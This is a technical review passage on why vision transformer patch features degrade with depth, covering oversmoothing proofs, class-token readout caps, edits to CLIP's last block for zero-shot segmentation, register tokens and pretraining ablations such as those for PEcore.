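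Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that attention weights always act as a low-pass filter when applied repeatedly, whatever the queries and keys. In the limit, only the average over all tokens survives, even if every layer has different weights. They use "high-frequency" for everything except the average, so the theorem predicts the loss of broad layout as well as fine edges.

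They also bound the rate of loss. With 1,024 tokens and attention scores between −2 and 2, one attention step multiplies the high-frequency part by at most 7.2 times the most that the value weights can stretch a vector. The bound guarantees a decrease only if those weights shrink every vector to less than about a seventh of its length. Like the error bound behind DSE, it is too loose to predict what a particular encoder does. Wang and colleagues doubt the faster rate of Dong and colleagues. They think the proof may be deficient or its assumptions incomplete.

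A residual connection adds 1 to the multiplier, so the multiplier always exceeds 1 and the bound no longer implies any decrease. Wang and colleagues still call the dilution of high frequencies inevitable, because in their analysis residual connections and feed-forward steps amplify all frequencies by the same factor.

Measurements on trained networks contradict part of this account. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) compared the strength of the highest and lowest frequencies in a vision transformer's feature maps on ImageNet after each step. Attention nearly always weakened the high frequencies relative to the low ones, except in the early layers, where it strengthened them. The feed-forward steps also strengthened the high frequencies, but these still tended to decline over the whole network.

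Park and Kim also found that the variance among the tokens falls at attention steps, rises at feed-forward steps and tends to grow with depth. The growth with depth is the opposite of collapse, although variance also grows if all the vectors get longer.

Low-pass filtering does not necessarily destroy detail. A head that combines neighbouring tokens can amplify the weakened frequencies, as a sharpening filter does with a blurred photograph, provided that the detail has not fallen below the noise. A linear layer applied to each token separately cannot do this. Wang and colleagues tried to counter the filtering inside the network by splitting each attention map into a uniform average and a remainder, and learning a weight for the remainder. Performance rose by up to 1.1% for DeiT and 0.5% for Swin, so the filtering was probably not a major constraint on those models.

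### Why the learned weights matter

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, dispute that smoothing is inevitable. They keep the residual connection and assume that every layer has the same attention map and weights. Any arrangement of tokens is then a sum of patterns, each of which grows by a fixed factor per layer:

- growth factor = 1 + λμ

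λ belongs to the attention map and μ to the combined value and output weights. The pattern in which all tokens are identical has λ = 1, and every other pattern has a smaller λ.

If a varied pattern has λ = 0.2 and μ is 0.5, each layer multiplies the uniform pattern by 1.5 and the varied one by 1.1. After 12 layers, the varied pattern's size relative to the uniform one has fallen to about 2% of its starting value. If μ is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the varied pattern shrinks more slowly than the uniform one. Attention is the same in both cases, so whether the layer blurs or sharpens depends on the sign of μ, which is learned.

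Sharpening loses some information, because a single pattern eventually dominates and the tokens become multiples of one vector. Dovonon and colleagues found that four models trained on ImageNet, including ViT-B and ViT-L, became smoother with depth, while a tiny model trained on the small images of CIFAR became less smooth.

DINOv2-g and AIMv2-3B share the same basic design, and attention averages values in both, but only in AIMv2-3B is tracking much worse with features from the last layer than with features from the best layer. This difference can be explained by an argument that depends on the learned weights, but not by the architecture alone.

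### Patches that attend to the class token

In November 2026 Ma and colleagues published a proposition about one particular source of uniformity, the class-token readout. It assumes that every patch gives at least a share e of its attention to the class token in each layer. Write h_i for a patch token, h_C for the class token, and a_iC and a_ij for the attention that patch i pays to the class token and to patch j. These weights sum to one. The simplified network is:

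- h_i′ = h_i + a_iC·h_C + Σ a_ij·h_j
- h_C′ = 2h_C

In the second line, attention returns the class token itself and the residual connection adds it to the original, so it doubles in length and keeps its direction. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let d_i = h_i − h_C be the difference between a patch and the class token, and replace each h_j with h_C + d_j. Because the weights sum to one, the class-token terms add up to exactly h_C, which gives h_i′ = h_i + h_C + Σ a_ij·d_j.
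2. Subtract h_C′ = 2h_C from both sides. The result is d_i′ = d_i + Σ a_ij·d_j.
3. Let D be the length of the longest difference. The weights on patches sum to at most 1 − e, so no new difference is longer than D + (1 − e)D = (2 − e)D.
4. The class token has doubled, so the largest difference relative to its length shrinks by at least a factor of (2 − e)/2 = 1 − e/2.

With e = 0.1 the factor is 0.95 per layer, so at most 0.54 of the relative distance remains after 12 layers and at most 0.29 after 24. If the distance started equal to the class token's length, after 24 layers every patch would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the class token, and therefore a high similarity to every other patch.

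The result depends heavily on e. If a patch spread its attention evenly over 1,024 patches and the class token, e would be about 0.001, and the bound would still allow 99% of the distance to remain after 24 layers. Rogue tokens in DINOv2-L attend to the class token far more than that, but the proposition requires a minimum that every patch meets in every layer.

The model's simplifications also matter. It omits feed-forward steps, which restore variation between tokens in Park and Kim's measurements, and normalisation, which in DINOv2 separates the class token from the patches before each attention step. Its class token never changes direction, although a real one collects information from the patches through the layers.

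Doubling is also unrealistic, because 24 doublings would multiply the class token's length by almost 17 million. If each layer instead added only s times the attention output, the same proof would give a factor of 1 − s·e/(1 + s). With s = 0.1 and e = 0.1, up to 80% of the distance could remain after 24 layers, compared with 29% in the original model.

Finally, the model uses identity projections, so values pass through attention unchanged. This sets every μ in Dovonon and colleagues' analysis to 1, which is a smoothing case. If all patches paid uniform attention to one another and none to the class token, the differences between them would stay constant while their average doubled, so they would still become more alike. In this model, attention among patches therefore makes them more alike, and the class-token readout makes them end up near the class token.

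The proposition does not explain why only some patches become global. It predicts that all patches approach the class token, whereas in DINOv2-L a few background patches change drastically and most stay local. The mathematical model takes the attention weights as inputs, so it does not explain why a patch of sky would attend to the class token more than a patch of dog does. Ma and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which patches that resemble the class token attract more of its attention and so feed global information back into it. This is plausible, but the proof does not cover it.

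The proposition also does not explain the long vectors. In the model, every patch vector approaches the class token in length, but in DINOv2-L the rogue tokens are far longer than other patches. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and base their causal claim on experiments that cap the class-token readout in trained encoders.

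## Editing encoders after training

The proofs take attention weights as given, so they cannot show which part of a trained encoder makes its patch tokens worse. Researchers can look for that part by changing one component of the trained network and measuring the result. Most of these edits are to the last block of CLIP, where changing a few lines of code can triple the model's score on open-vocabulary segmentation. Others are to earlier layers, where global tokens form.

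### Why CLIP's last block handles patches badly

The usual test assigns each patch the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores about 3 mIoU on ADE20K and about 6 on COCO-Stuff, where supervised models often reach about 40.

Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, trace the failure to how CLIP trains its last layer. The loss depends only on the class token's output, so in that layer patches affect the loss only through their keys and values. The layer also computes an output for every patch with the same weights, but the loss doesn't use these outputs. In earlier layers, patch outputs do affect the loss because they feed the next layer.

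They then rewrite the pooling step that produces the image vector:

- image vector = F(Σ aᵢvᵢ) = Σ aᵢF(vᵢ)

CLIP's image vector is F(Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ), where aᵢ is the attention that the global query pays to patch i, vᵢ is the patch's value vector and F is the linear output layer. Because F is linear, this equals Σᵢ aᵢF(vᵢ), a weighted average of the vectors F(vᵢ), so each F(vᵢ) already lies in the space that CLIP compares with text. MaskCLIP drops the queries and keys and uses F(vᵢ) as the feature of patch i, which amounts to letting each patch attend only to itself. In a vision transformer, it also keeps the residual connection.

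Zhou and colleagues developed this edit after fine-tuning failed. They put CLIP's weights into a standard segmentation network and trained it on some of the classes in a dataset. It segmented those classes well but the others badly, probably because training had broken the match between image features and text. MaskCLIP leaves the weights unchanged. When they used its predictions as labels for PASCAL VOC classes that had no annotations, a standard segmentation network reached 86.1 mIoU on those classes, against 35.6 for the best earlier method.

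### Replacing the query-key scores

In *SCLIP*, Wang, Mei and Yuille (2023) noticed that CLIP often recognises the right classes but puts them in the wrong places. In a picture of flamingos in water, it labelled the birds as water and the water as flamingo. The last layer's attention maps looked much the same for every patch, so each patch collected a similar mixture of values.

SCLIP changes how the last layer computes its attention weights:

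- original: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)
- SCLIP: softmax(QQᵀ/√d) + softmax(KKᵀ/√d)

The rows of Q and K are the tokens' query and key vectors, each of length d. Comparing queries with queries and keys with keys makes a patch attend mostly to itself and to patches that resemble it. Average mIoU over eight benchmarks rose from 14.1 to 38.2.

The trained query and key weights contribute little to this gain, and almost any measure of similarity between patches works. When Wang and colleagues replaced these weights with a single random matrix, SCLIP still scored 57.1 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 59.1 for the default and 18.8 for unedited CLIP. Comparing the tokens directly, with no projection, gave 57.5.

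They also tried keeping the original scores but letting each patch attend only within a small window around itself. On VOC, a window of 3 by 3 patches gave 42.9, close to the 43.4 of MaskCLIP, whose window is effectively a single patch. Windows of 5 and 7 gave 30.5 and 28.1, so with the original scores, results get worse as each patch attends to more neighbours. SCLIP does far better while letting each patch attend to the whole image, so the problem is that the original scores give weight to the wrong patches, not that long-range attention is harmful in itself.

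Hajimiri, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2024), in *Pay Attention to Your Neighbours*, object that SCLIP does not guarantee that a patch attends to itself. Dot products grow with vector length, so a patch with a very long key can draw more attention than the patch that is asking. Their method, NACLIP, uses key-key similarity and adds a bonus for nearby patches:

- score of patch j for patch i = kᵢ·kⱼ/√d + exp(−r²/2σ²)

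Here r is the distance between the two patches on the grid, and σ is 5 patches. The bonus is at most 1, so the formula as written multiplies a patch's weight by at most e, about 2.7, relative to a distant patch with the same similarity. This mildly favours neighbours without excluding distant patches.

With the rest of the block unchanged, the bonus alone (all similarities set to zero) raised the eight-benchmark average from 13.6 to 25.9. Key-key similarity alone raised it to 25.4, and both together to 27.9. The bonus is a fixed pattern that ignores the image, yet it did as well as comparing the image's patches, which suggests that much of the gain comes from discarding the original query-key scores.

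### The residual connection

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, argue that these methods work on the wrong part of the block. After attention, a token in the last block is the sum of two pieces:

- X_sum = X_res + X_attn

X_res is the token as it entered the block, carried forward by the residual connection, and X_attn is what attention adds. Lan and colleagues segmented COCO-Stuff with CLIP ViT-B/16, using each term alone and then their sum. X_attn scored 11.6 mIoU, X_res scored 0.01, and the sum scored 4.4.

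Their main argument is that improving the attention output hardly changes the result if the residual dominates the sum of the two. In ViT-B/16, the residual is fairly small, and every replacement of the query-key scores helps. In ViT-L/14, it is much larger, and the query-query and key-key versions do worse than the original attention.

To test this, they multiplied X_attn by a factor α before adding it to the residual. Segmentation improved as α grew for every type of attention they tried, and it fell sharply when α dropped below 1. This offers another explanation for part of SCLIP's success. SCLIP adds two sets of attention weights that each sum to one, so its attention output is roughly twice the usual size, which is close to setting α to 2. MaskCLIP benefits similarly, because each patch attends only to itself and so avoids the shrinkage that comes from averaging values that point in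 different directions.

Lan and colleagues then looked for why the residual is so unhelpful. In CLIP, a few of its entries grow very large with depth, and the largest values at the last layer are nearly 90 times those of the early layers. The same entries are large in most patches, so cosine similarity can hardly distinguish the patch vectors. DINO ViT-B/16 shows no such growth. They attribute the difference to CLIP's image-level supervision, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence for that.

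However, any local detail in X_attn must already have been in X_res, because attention computes its values from the normalised residual. The score of 0.01 means that large shared components mask this detail, which is in a form that text vectors cannot match.

ClearCLIP and NACLIP both remove the residual connection and the feed-forward step from the last block. ClearCLIP also uses query-query attention. Both groups tested their new attention and the smaller block separately, and the results agree closely. The table gives average mIoU for CLIP ViT-B/16.

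| Edit to the last block | ClearCLIP, five benchmarks | NACLIP, eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| New attention only | 27.3 | 27.9 |
| Residual and feed-forward removed only | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Both | 37.5 | 39.4 |

Each edit alone more than doubles the score. Together they gain about 25 points, less than the 30-point sum of their separate gains, so they partly fix the same problem. The noise cannot come from the attention scores alone or from the residual connection alone.

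The feed-forward step matters less than the residual. With query-query attention, removing only the residual raised the ClearCLIP average from 27.3 to 33.7, while removing only the feed-forward step lowered it to 25.9. Removing both raised it to 37.5. Lan and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward step hurts only once the residual is gone, because its input is then unlike anything from pretraining.

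### Larger encoders and borrowed attention

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *ResCLIP*, looked at the attention maps of the earlier layers and found that they still follow objects. A patch on a cat attends to other parts of the cat in the middle layers but not in the last one. ResCLIP therefore averages the original query-key attention of several middle layers and mixes it with the attention of a method such as NACLIP:

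- A = (1 − λ)·A_similarity + λ·A_middle

A λ of around 0.5 worked best. In a second step, ResCLIP takes an initial segmentation map, finds the patches that received the same class, and raises the attention among them, with less weight for distant or unconnected regions. On PASCAL VOC without the background class, the borrowed attention alone raised NACLIP's mIoU from 79.7 to 85.5, the second step alone raised it to 81.5, and the two together raised it to 86.0.

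The table compares the methods on the five benchmarks without a background class, using the figures that Yang and colleagues collected.

| Method | Attention in the last block | Residual connection | ADE20K, ViT-B/16 | Average, ViT-B/16 | Average, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Query-key | Kept | 2.1 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| MaskCLIP | Each patch to itself | Kept | 9.8 | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| SCLIP | Query-query plus key-key | Kept | 16.1 | 37.1 | 23.6 |
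| ClearCLIP | Query-query | Removed | 16.7 | 37.5 | 34.5 |
| NACLIP | Key-key plus neighbour bonus | Removed | 17.4 | 38.2 | 36.2 |
| NACLIP with ResCLIP | As NACLIP, mixed with middle layers | Removed | 18.0 | 40.3 | 39.1 |

Differences of a point or two between methods mean little, because the protocols vary. SCLIP's published scores use reworded class names, and without the rewording Lan and colleagues measured an average of 35.2 instead of 37.1. MaskCLIP scores 12.6 on Cityscapes in this comparison and 24.9 in the one by Wang and colleagues.

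The drop from ViT-B to ViT-L is too large for such explanations to account for. Yang and colleagues report that earlier methods typically lose more than 2 points with the larger encoder and that SCLIP loses 13.5. ClearCLIP and NACLIP, which remove the residual connection, lose 3.0 and 2.0, as expected from the argument about norms. Adding ResCLIP to SCLIP recovers 13.1 points on ViT-L, so better attention can also make up for much of the drop.

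Yang and colleagues report that the choice of middle layers mattered only moderately. On VOC, layers 6 to 9 scored 86.0, layers 8 to 11 scored 85.8 and the first layer alone scored 81.1. Wang and colleagues had found a different pattern when they replaced the last layer's attention entirely with a map from one earlier layer. Layers 1 to 5 gave between 41.5 and 43.0 on VOC, but layer 7 gave only 21.9. ResCLIP uses borrowed attention as half of a mixture in a block without a residual connection, which may explain why its middle layers work so well.

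Wysoczańska, Siméoni and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-DINOiser*, found that the information needed to group patches can also be read directly from CLIP's features. Using 1,000 unlabelled images, they trained one small convolution on the tokens of layer 10 of 12 to predict which patches have similar DINO features. Averaging MaskCLIP's features over the patches that the convolution grouped together improved segmentation about as much as grouping them with DINO. They kept the encoder frozen, so CLIP must already contain the layout of objects two layers before its output.

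### Matching text is a separate problem

The best edited CLIP reaches only 18 mIoU on ADE20K. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* reports 40.2 for a linear layer on the output patches of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, with the last block left intact. The final tokens therefore hold much more class information than their similarity to text suggests.

A trained linear layer can learn to ignore whatever all patches share, and it can fit its own direction for each class. Text vectors are fixed, and pretraining matched them only to the class token's output. Much of the gain from last-block edits therefore comes from a better match between patches and text. The edits are weaker evidence about whether spatial detail disappears with depth, because deleting part of a block cannot add detail. Their large gains also provide little evidence about DINOv2 or DINOv3, which have no text encoder to match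 and which researchers test with trained heads or by comparing patches.

### Blocking the class-token readout

The remaining edits concern global tokens. In DINOv2-L, global tokens read the class token strongly from about block 13, before their norms rise (block 17) and before the class token concentrates on them (block 18). Ma and colleagues found the same order in two other encoders. In DINOv2-g, this reading increases from about layer 12 and the norms from about layer 17. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the reading increases from layer 8 and the norms from about layer 10.

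To test whether the readout causes the later changes, Ma and colleagues capped the attention that any patch can pay to the class token at a value Ω, in every block, and shared the excess among the other tokens in proportion:

- new attention from patch i to the class token = min(a_iC, Ω)
- new attention from patch i to patch j = a_ij · (1 − min(a_iC, Ω)) / (1 − a_iC)

If 0.40 of a patch's attention goes to the class token and the cap is 0.1, the class token's share falls to 0.1 and each of the patch's other weights grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The edit does not apply to the class token's own attention.

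The table shows the results for DINOv2-L on 100 images. Ma and colleagues chose the global tokens in the unedited model and followed the same patches throughout. The norms are from the second-to-last block, and the attention values are the class token's total attention to each group in the last block.

| Cap on readout | Norm, global tokens | Norm, foreground | Norm, other background | Attention to global tokens | Attention to foreground | Attention to other background |
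|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 0.286 | 0.415 | 0.221 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55.3 | 52.6 | 0.247 | 0.410 | 0.258 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 0.216 | 0.419 | 0.271 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 0.139 | 0.450 | 0.293 |
| 0 | 124 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 0.115 | 0.450 | 0.301 |

Completely blocking the readout cut the norms of the global tokens by 76% and those of foreground patches by less than 10%. Each tighter cap lowered the norms further, as expected if the readout drives them. A general disturbance of the network would probably have changed ordinary patches as well. The problem also did not simply move to other patches, because the average norm in the background fell, and new outliers there would have raised it.

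The class token's attention to global tokens fell by 0.171. Only 0.035 of that attention moved to foreground patches, which cover the objects, while 0.080 moved to other background patches.

The effect varies widely between encoders. In DINOv2-g, fully blocking the readout lowered the norm of the global tokens from 478 to 53, about the same as an ordinary patch. In DINOv2-L, their norm remained more than twice that of other patches. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, it fell only from 108.8 to 89.2, while ordinary patches stayed near 24. The readout therefore accounts for nearly all of the excess norm in DINOv2-g, most of it in DINOv2-L and less than a quarter in OpenCLIP. Some other route must also exist, since PEcore G develops global tokens without a class token.

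The cap applies to all blocks at once, so the experiment does not show that the readout around blocks 13 to 15 is what matters. Capping attention to another token by the same amount would test whether the class token is special.

### Moving global tokens to an added register

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* examines a slightly later stage of the process, when norms jump after one feed-forward step, in layer 6 of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and layer 17 of DINOv2-L. A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of the feed-forward step. Fewer than 10 neurons in OpenCLIP and fewer than 25 in DINOv2 had consistently high activations on outlier patches. Averaging each neuron's activation over outlier patches is enough to find these "register neurons".

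Editing register neurons moves the outliers. For each register neuron, the researchers copied its highest activation to a chosen token and set its activation to zero at every other token. The chosen token then developed a high norm and attracted the class token's attention, while the original outliers became ordinary. The researchers could place outliers on any patch and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. The same edit had little effect on randomly chosen neurons, even when they were given the register neurons' high activations, so the result depends on which neurons are activated and not just on how large the activations are.

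A test-time register is an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros and receives the outlier activations, which cleans up the image's other tokens. It gives a model some of the benefit of trained registers without retraining. The global information moves to the register along with the high norm. A linear classifier given only this token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as one given an outlier patch from the unedited model, while one given a patch from the centre of the image reached 73.3%.

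The encoder also needs the large vector to be present somewhere. Setting the register neurons to zero, with no register to hold their activations, lowered OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Ma and colleagues suppress the large norms without moving them elsewhere. Their main experiments measure dense tasks and attention maps, so they don't show whether blocking the readout similarly lowers classification accuracy.

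Another test examined whether global tokens lose their local content. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes the wrong class name on an object and the model classifies the object by the text. On a dataset of about 1,000 such images, the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 7.5% when the Berkeley researchers moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the writing, and to 7.6% when those patches were painted over in the image. At least for the class token, turning a patch into a global token therefore removes its local content as effectively as erasing its pixels. This is stronger evidence than the earlier probes of outlier patches, which compared patches that differed in many ways before they became outliers. The test does not show whether a decoder could still recover the writing from the patch itself.

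Removing the outliers from DINOv2-L improves object discovery far more than segmentation. On VOC 2007, LOST located an object in 32.2% of images using DINOv2-L features without registers, 53.8% with a test-time register and 56.2% with trained ones. The test-time register raised ADE20K mIoU with a linear layer from 48.2 to 49.1 and lowered depth error on NYUv2 from 0.387 to 0.378. LOST builds a graph from the similarities between all patches, so a few outliers can distort its results. A linear segmentation head scores each patch separately, so outliers affect only their own pixels. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the same edit raised the LOST score only from 30.8 to 30.9 and ADE20K mIoU from 40.2 to 40.3.

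### Three repairs that restrict the readout

Ma and colleagues used the cap as a repair and added two others that also change the weights or the values. All three prevent information in the class token from reaching the patches when the model runs.

**Masking** sets the cap to zero in every block and changes nothing else.

**Surgery** also edits the values of patch tokens in a few middle layers. The value matrix multiplies each entry of a token by one of its columns and adds up the results. Using 500 ImageNet images, the procedure finds the columns that contribute unusually strongly to the class token's value in image after image. It keeps at most three of them per attention head, scales each to length one and collects them in a matrix D. The value z of each patch then becomes:

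- z′ = z − αD·max(0, Dᵀz)

The edit acts only on components that point the same way as the chosen columns. With a single direction, a component of size c becomes (1 − α)c, so an α of 1 removes it, an α of 2 reverses its sign, and an α of 7 turns it into −6c. Ma and colleagues describe this as suppressing the class token's contribution, but they set α to 2.0 for DINOv2-L, 3.8 for DINOv2-g and 7.0 for OpenCLIP. Surgery therefore pushes patches away from the class token's direction instead of only removing their component along it.

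**Fine-tuning** briefly retrains the whole encoder. The DINOv2-L version ran for 1,000 updates, keeping the class token close to the original model's. The OpenCLIP version continued contrastive training on about two million image-text pairs with the text encoder frozen. Both add a penalty on excess kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few patches attend far more to the class token than the rest do. The penalty therefore targets these outliers without suppressing moderate attention to the class token.

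The table compares the repairs against registers. TokenCut finds an object without labels by splitting the patches into two groups by similarity. Its score is the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which it locates an object correctly. The OpenCLIP columns show results for zero-shot segmentation from text.

| Edit | DINOv2-L, TokenCut | DINOv2-g, TokenCut | OpenCLIP-L, VOC 2012 mIoU | OpenCLIP-L, ADE20K mIoU |
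|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 52.4 | 33.35 | 3.08 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 64.8 | – | – |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 62.2 | 35.13 | 3.11 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 62.1 | 40.51 | 3.68 |
| Surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 | 42.95 | 3.54 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | – | 45.11 | 4.92 |

Masking helped DINOv2-g by 9.7 points but DINOv2-L by only 1.6. This fits the norm measurements, in which blocking the readout removed almost all the outliers from the larger model but not from the smaller one. On DINOv2-L, a test-time register did better than masking. Surgery and fine-tuning did about as well as trained registers. Ma and colleagues chose the best TokenCut settings separately for each method and dataset, so one-point differences are not meaningful.

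They also turned the class token's last-layer attention map into a foreground mask and scored it on ImageNet-Segmentation. For DINOv2-L, mIoU rose from 55.2 to 59.3 with masking, 61.3 with surgery, 64.6 with a test-time register and 64.8 with fine-tuning. The model with trained registers scored only 52.0. The Berkeley researchers ran a similar test with a different setup, and a test-time register raised the score only from 38.3 to 38.9. These scores evidently depend heavily on how researchers turn the attention map into a mask.

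On OpenCLIP, masking raised VOC 2012 mIoU from 33.35 to 40.51 and improved results on the other five benchmarks. A test-time register added less than 2 points on VOC 2012 and almost nothing elsewhere. Masking barely reduces the outlier norms in OpenCLIP, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping global content out of ordinary patches as well. Fine-tuning did best on every benchmark, but some of that gain could come from the extra training itself.

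### Which edits show a cause

An edit that improves segmentation shows that the original component interfered with that task. To show that the component caused the damage, a researcher also has to change only the suspected cause and see whether the damage changes. The register-neuron experiments do this best. They use random neurons as a control, the intervention works at any position, and the class token no longer reflects the chosen patch's local content. The experiments show how a patch becomes a global token but not why the neurons normally fire on patches of sky or wall.

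The readout experiments come close to establishing a cause for DINOv2, because they vary the strength of the intervention and measure the norms directly as well as the scores. Surgery and fine-tuning add little causal evidence. Surgery reverses part of the signal and fine-tuning changes every weight, so their better scores show only that these remedies work.

The last-block edits provide narrower causal evidence. Scaling the attention output up or down shows that a dominant residual harms text matching, and removing the residual helps most where it is largest. But none of these experiments changes the process that made the residual dominant. The claim that non-local attention is the cause has the least support. Restricting attention to neighbours helps, but SCLIP attends across the whole image and does better, and random projections work almost as well as trained ones.

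The residual and readout diagnoses could both be right, because the residual that enters the last block contains everything earlier layers have written to a patch, including whatever the patch read from the class token. If the readout were the main source of the noise, blocking it everywhere should recover most of what the last-block edits recover. But masking raised OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 only from 3.08 to 3.68 on ADE20K, while NACLIP raised CLIP ViT-L/14 from 1.2 to 17.3. The comparison is rough because the two encoders have different weights and masking leaves the last block's untrained patch queries in place. A cleaner test would apply both edits to one model, separately and together, as the two groups did for attention and the residual connection.

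## Pretraining runs that change one ingredient

Editing a finished encoder can show that a component harms the patch tokens, but it can't show what the network would have learned without that component. To find out, researchers pretrain the network again with something changed and compare the frozen features. These runs take a lot of compute, so most of them use models far smaller than PEcore G.

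### Eight changes to a plain CLIP recipe

Bolya and colleagues started with a plain CLIP recipe, which trains a 24-layer ViT-L/14 on 224-pixel images from a set of 2.3 billion image-text pairs. They then added eight changes one at a time, keeping each one and staying within the same computing budget. The table shows how well each version classifies images without further training, and its last column gives the average over ImageNet and five related test sets.

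| Version | Change | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average of six test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (plain CLIP) | 78.9 | 75.3 |
| 2 | Progressive resolution: 98, then 154, then 224 pixels | 78.9 | 75.1 |
| 3 | Batch size doubled to 64,000, with twice as many samples | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| 4 | LAMB, an optimizer for large batches, with a higher learning rate | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| 5 | Final stage at 336 pixels | 80.4 | 78.3 |
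| 6 | Rotary position embeddings, which encode relative position in every attention layer | 80.7 | 79.2 |
| 7 | Attention pooling | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| 8 | Heavier cropping, colour changes and flipping | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| 9 | A loss that makes patch tokens similar with and without masking | 81.3 | 80.9 |

Next, they froze all nine versions and trained a Mask R-CNN detector on every second layer of each. The best layer's box AP on COCO was almost 10 points higher in the last version than in the first.

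ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which changes would help detection. Progressive resolution left accuracy at 78.9% and halved the computation, yet it improved detection considerably. The larger batch and the new optimizer together added one point on ImageNet but did not improve detection. Both help the network fit the contrastive loss, so past some point a better fit to that loss apparently does not improve local features. Heavier augmentation, the higher final resolution and the rotary embeddings also helped detection.

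Bolya and colleagues suggest that progressive resolution works because the changing grid size stops the network from keeping its global tokens in the same places, which forces it to become more robust. They did not test this. Global tokens tend to appear in plain background, wherever that is in the image, but position also has some influence. Darcet and colleagues found that DINOv2's long tokens were more common near the border, and that at some grid positions more than 20% of tokens were long.

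Progressive resolution and attention pooling also moved the best layer deeper into the network. Attention pooling changed the shape of the layer-by-layer performance curve, while the other changes mostly raised or lowered it. The last layer stopped improving after version 2, so almost all the later gains were in layers that the encoder doesn't normally output, and the gap between the best layer and the last grew as the recipe improved.

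The same pattern held across model sizes. With the plain recipe, even the best layer stopped improving at about 300 million parameters (ViT-L), while the full recipe's best layer kept improving up to PEcore G. The last layer stagnated with both recipes. Earlier research had found that contrastive pretraining does not scale for tasks such as detection. Bolya and colleagues think the weak last layer may explain this, but it can only be part of the explanation because the plain recipe's best layer also stopped improving.

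Each change was made to a network that already had the earlier ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of any single change. Some steps also combined several changes. The fifth, for example, added a 336-pixel stage and redistributed the training samples among the other resolutions.

### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training three kinds of model with and without four registers: DeiT-III (base size), OpenCLIP (base size) and DINOv2 (large size). Registers removed the long tokens from all three. Each cell in the table gives the score without registers, then with them. The last column shows how often LOST located an object in VOC 2007 images.

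| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K mIoU | NYUv2 depth RMSE (lower is better) | Object located (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 / 84.7 | 38.9 / 39.1 | 0.511 / 0.512 | 11.7 / 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 / 78.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 38.8 / 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 / 84.8 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 0.378 / 0.366 | 35.3 / 55.4 |

Registers greatly improved object discovery in two of the models but barely changed segmentation, except in DINOv2. Object discovery did not improve in OpenCLIP, probably because LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which did not show the outliers even without registers.

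One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps and gave most of the benefit on dense tasks. ImageNet accuracy kept rising with more registers, up to the 16 that Darcet and colleagues tried. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. The global information moved to the registers along with the long tokens. In a model with one register, a classifier given only that register identified types of aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for a classifier given one long patch token from the model without registers.

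In a second experiment, Marouani and colleagues trained a DINOv2 ViT-L on ImageNet-22k with and without four registers, and the gain in segmentation did not reappear. ADE20K mIoU was 45.7 without registers and 45.6 with them. With registers, depth error on NYUv2 fell from 0.389 to 0.372, and COCO detection rose from 45.6 to 46.4 AP.

Training with registers may do little beyond moving the high-norm tokens out of the image patches. The method in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* adds a register to an already trained model and performs about as well as training with registers. Lappe and Giese recommend that future encoders have no registers and no residual connection for the class token, so that the image summary has to come from the patches. They are concerned with whether attention maps can be trusted, not with how well patch features work for segmentation.

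### Separate weights for the class token

A standard vision transformer applies the same weights to the class token and the patch tokens, although they serve different purposes. Normalization already separates them before attention, and Marouani and colleagues argue that the network uses up capacity on this separation. They therefore gave the class token its own copy of certain weights. The class and patch tokens still attend to each other, and the amount of computation is unchanged.

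The main tests used a DINOv2 ViT-L trained for 600,000 steps on ImageNet-22k. It had learned biases on the keys and values instead of registers, and these biases also suppress long tokens. The table shows the effect of separating different weights. "QKV" means the projections that produce queries, keys and values. Segmentation is the average mIoU over ADE20K, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, and depth is the average error over three datasets.

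| Separate weights | Extra parameters | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation mIoU | Depth RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalization, all blocks | 0.05% | 85.1 | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| QKV, first third of blocks | about 8% | 85.4 | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Both of these | 8% | 85.2 | 66.6 | 1.165 |
| Both, plus all other layers in the first third | 33% | 85.3 | 66.1 | 1.174 |

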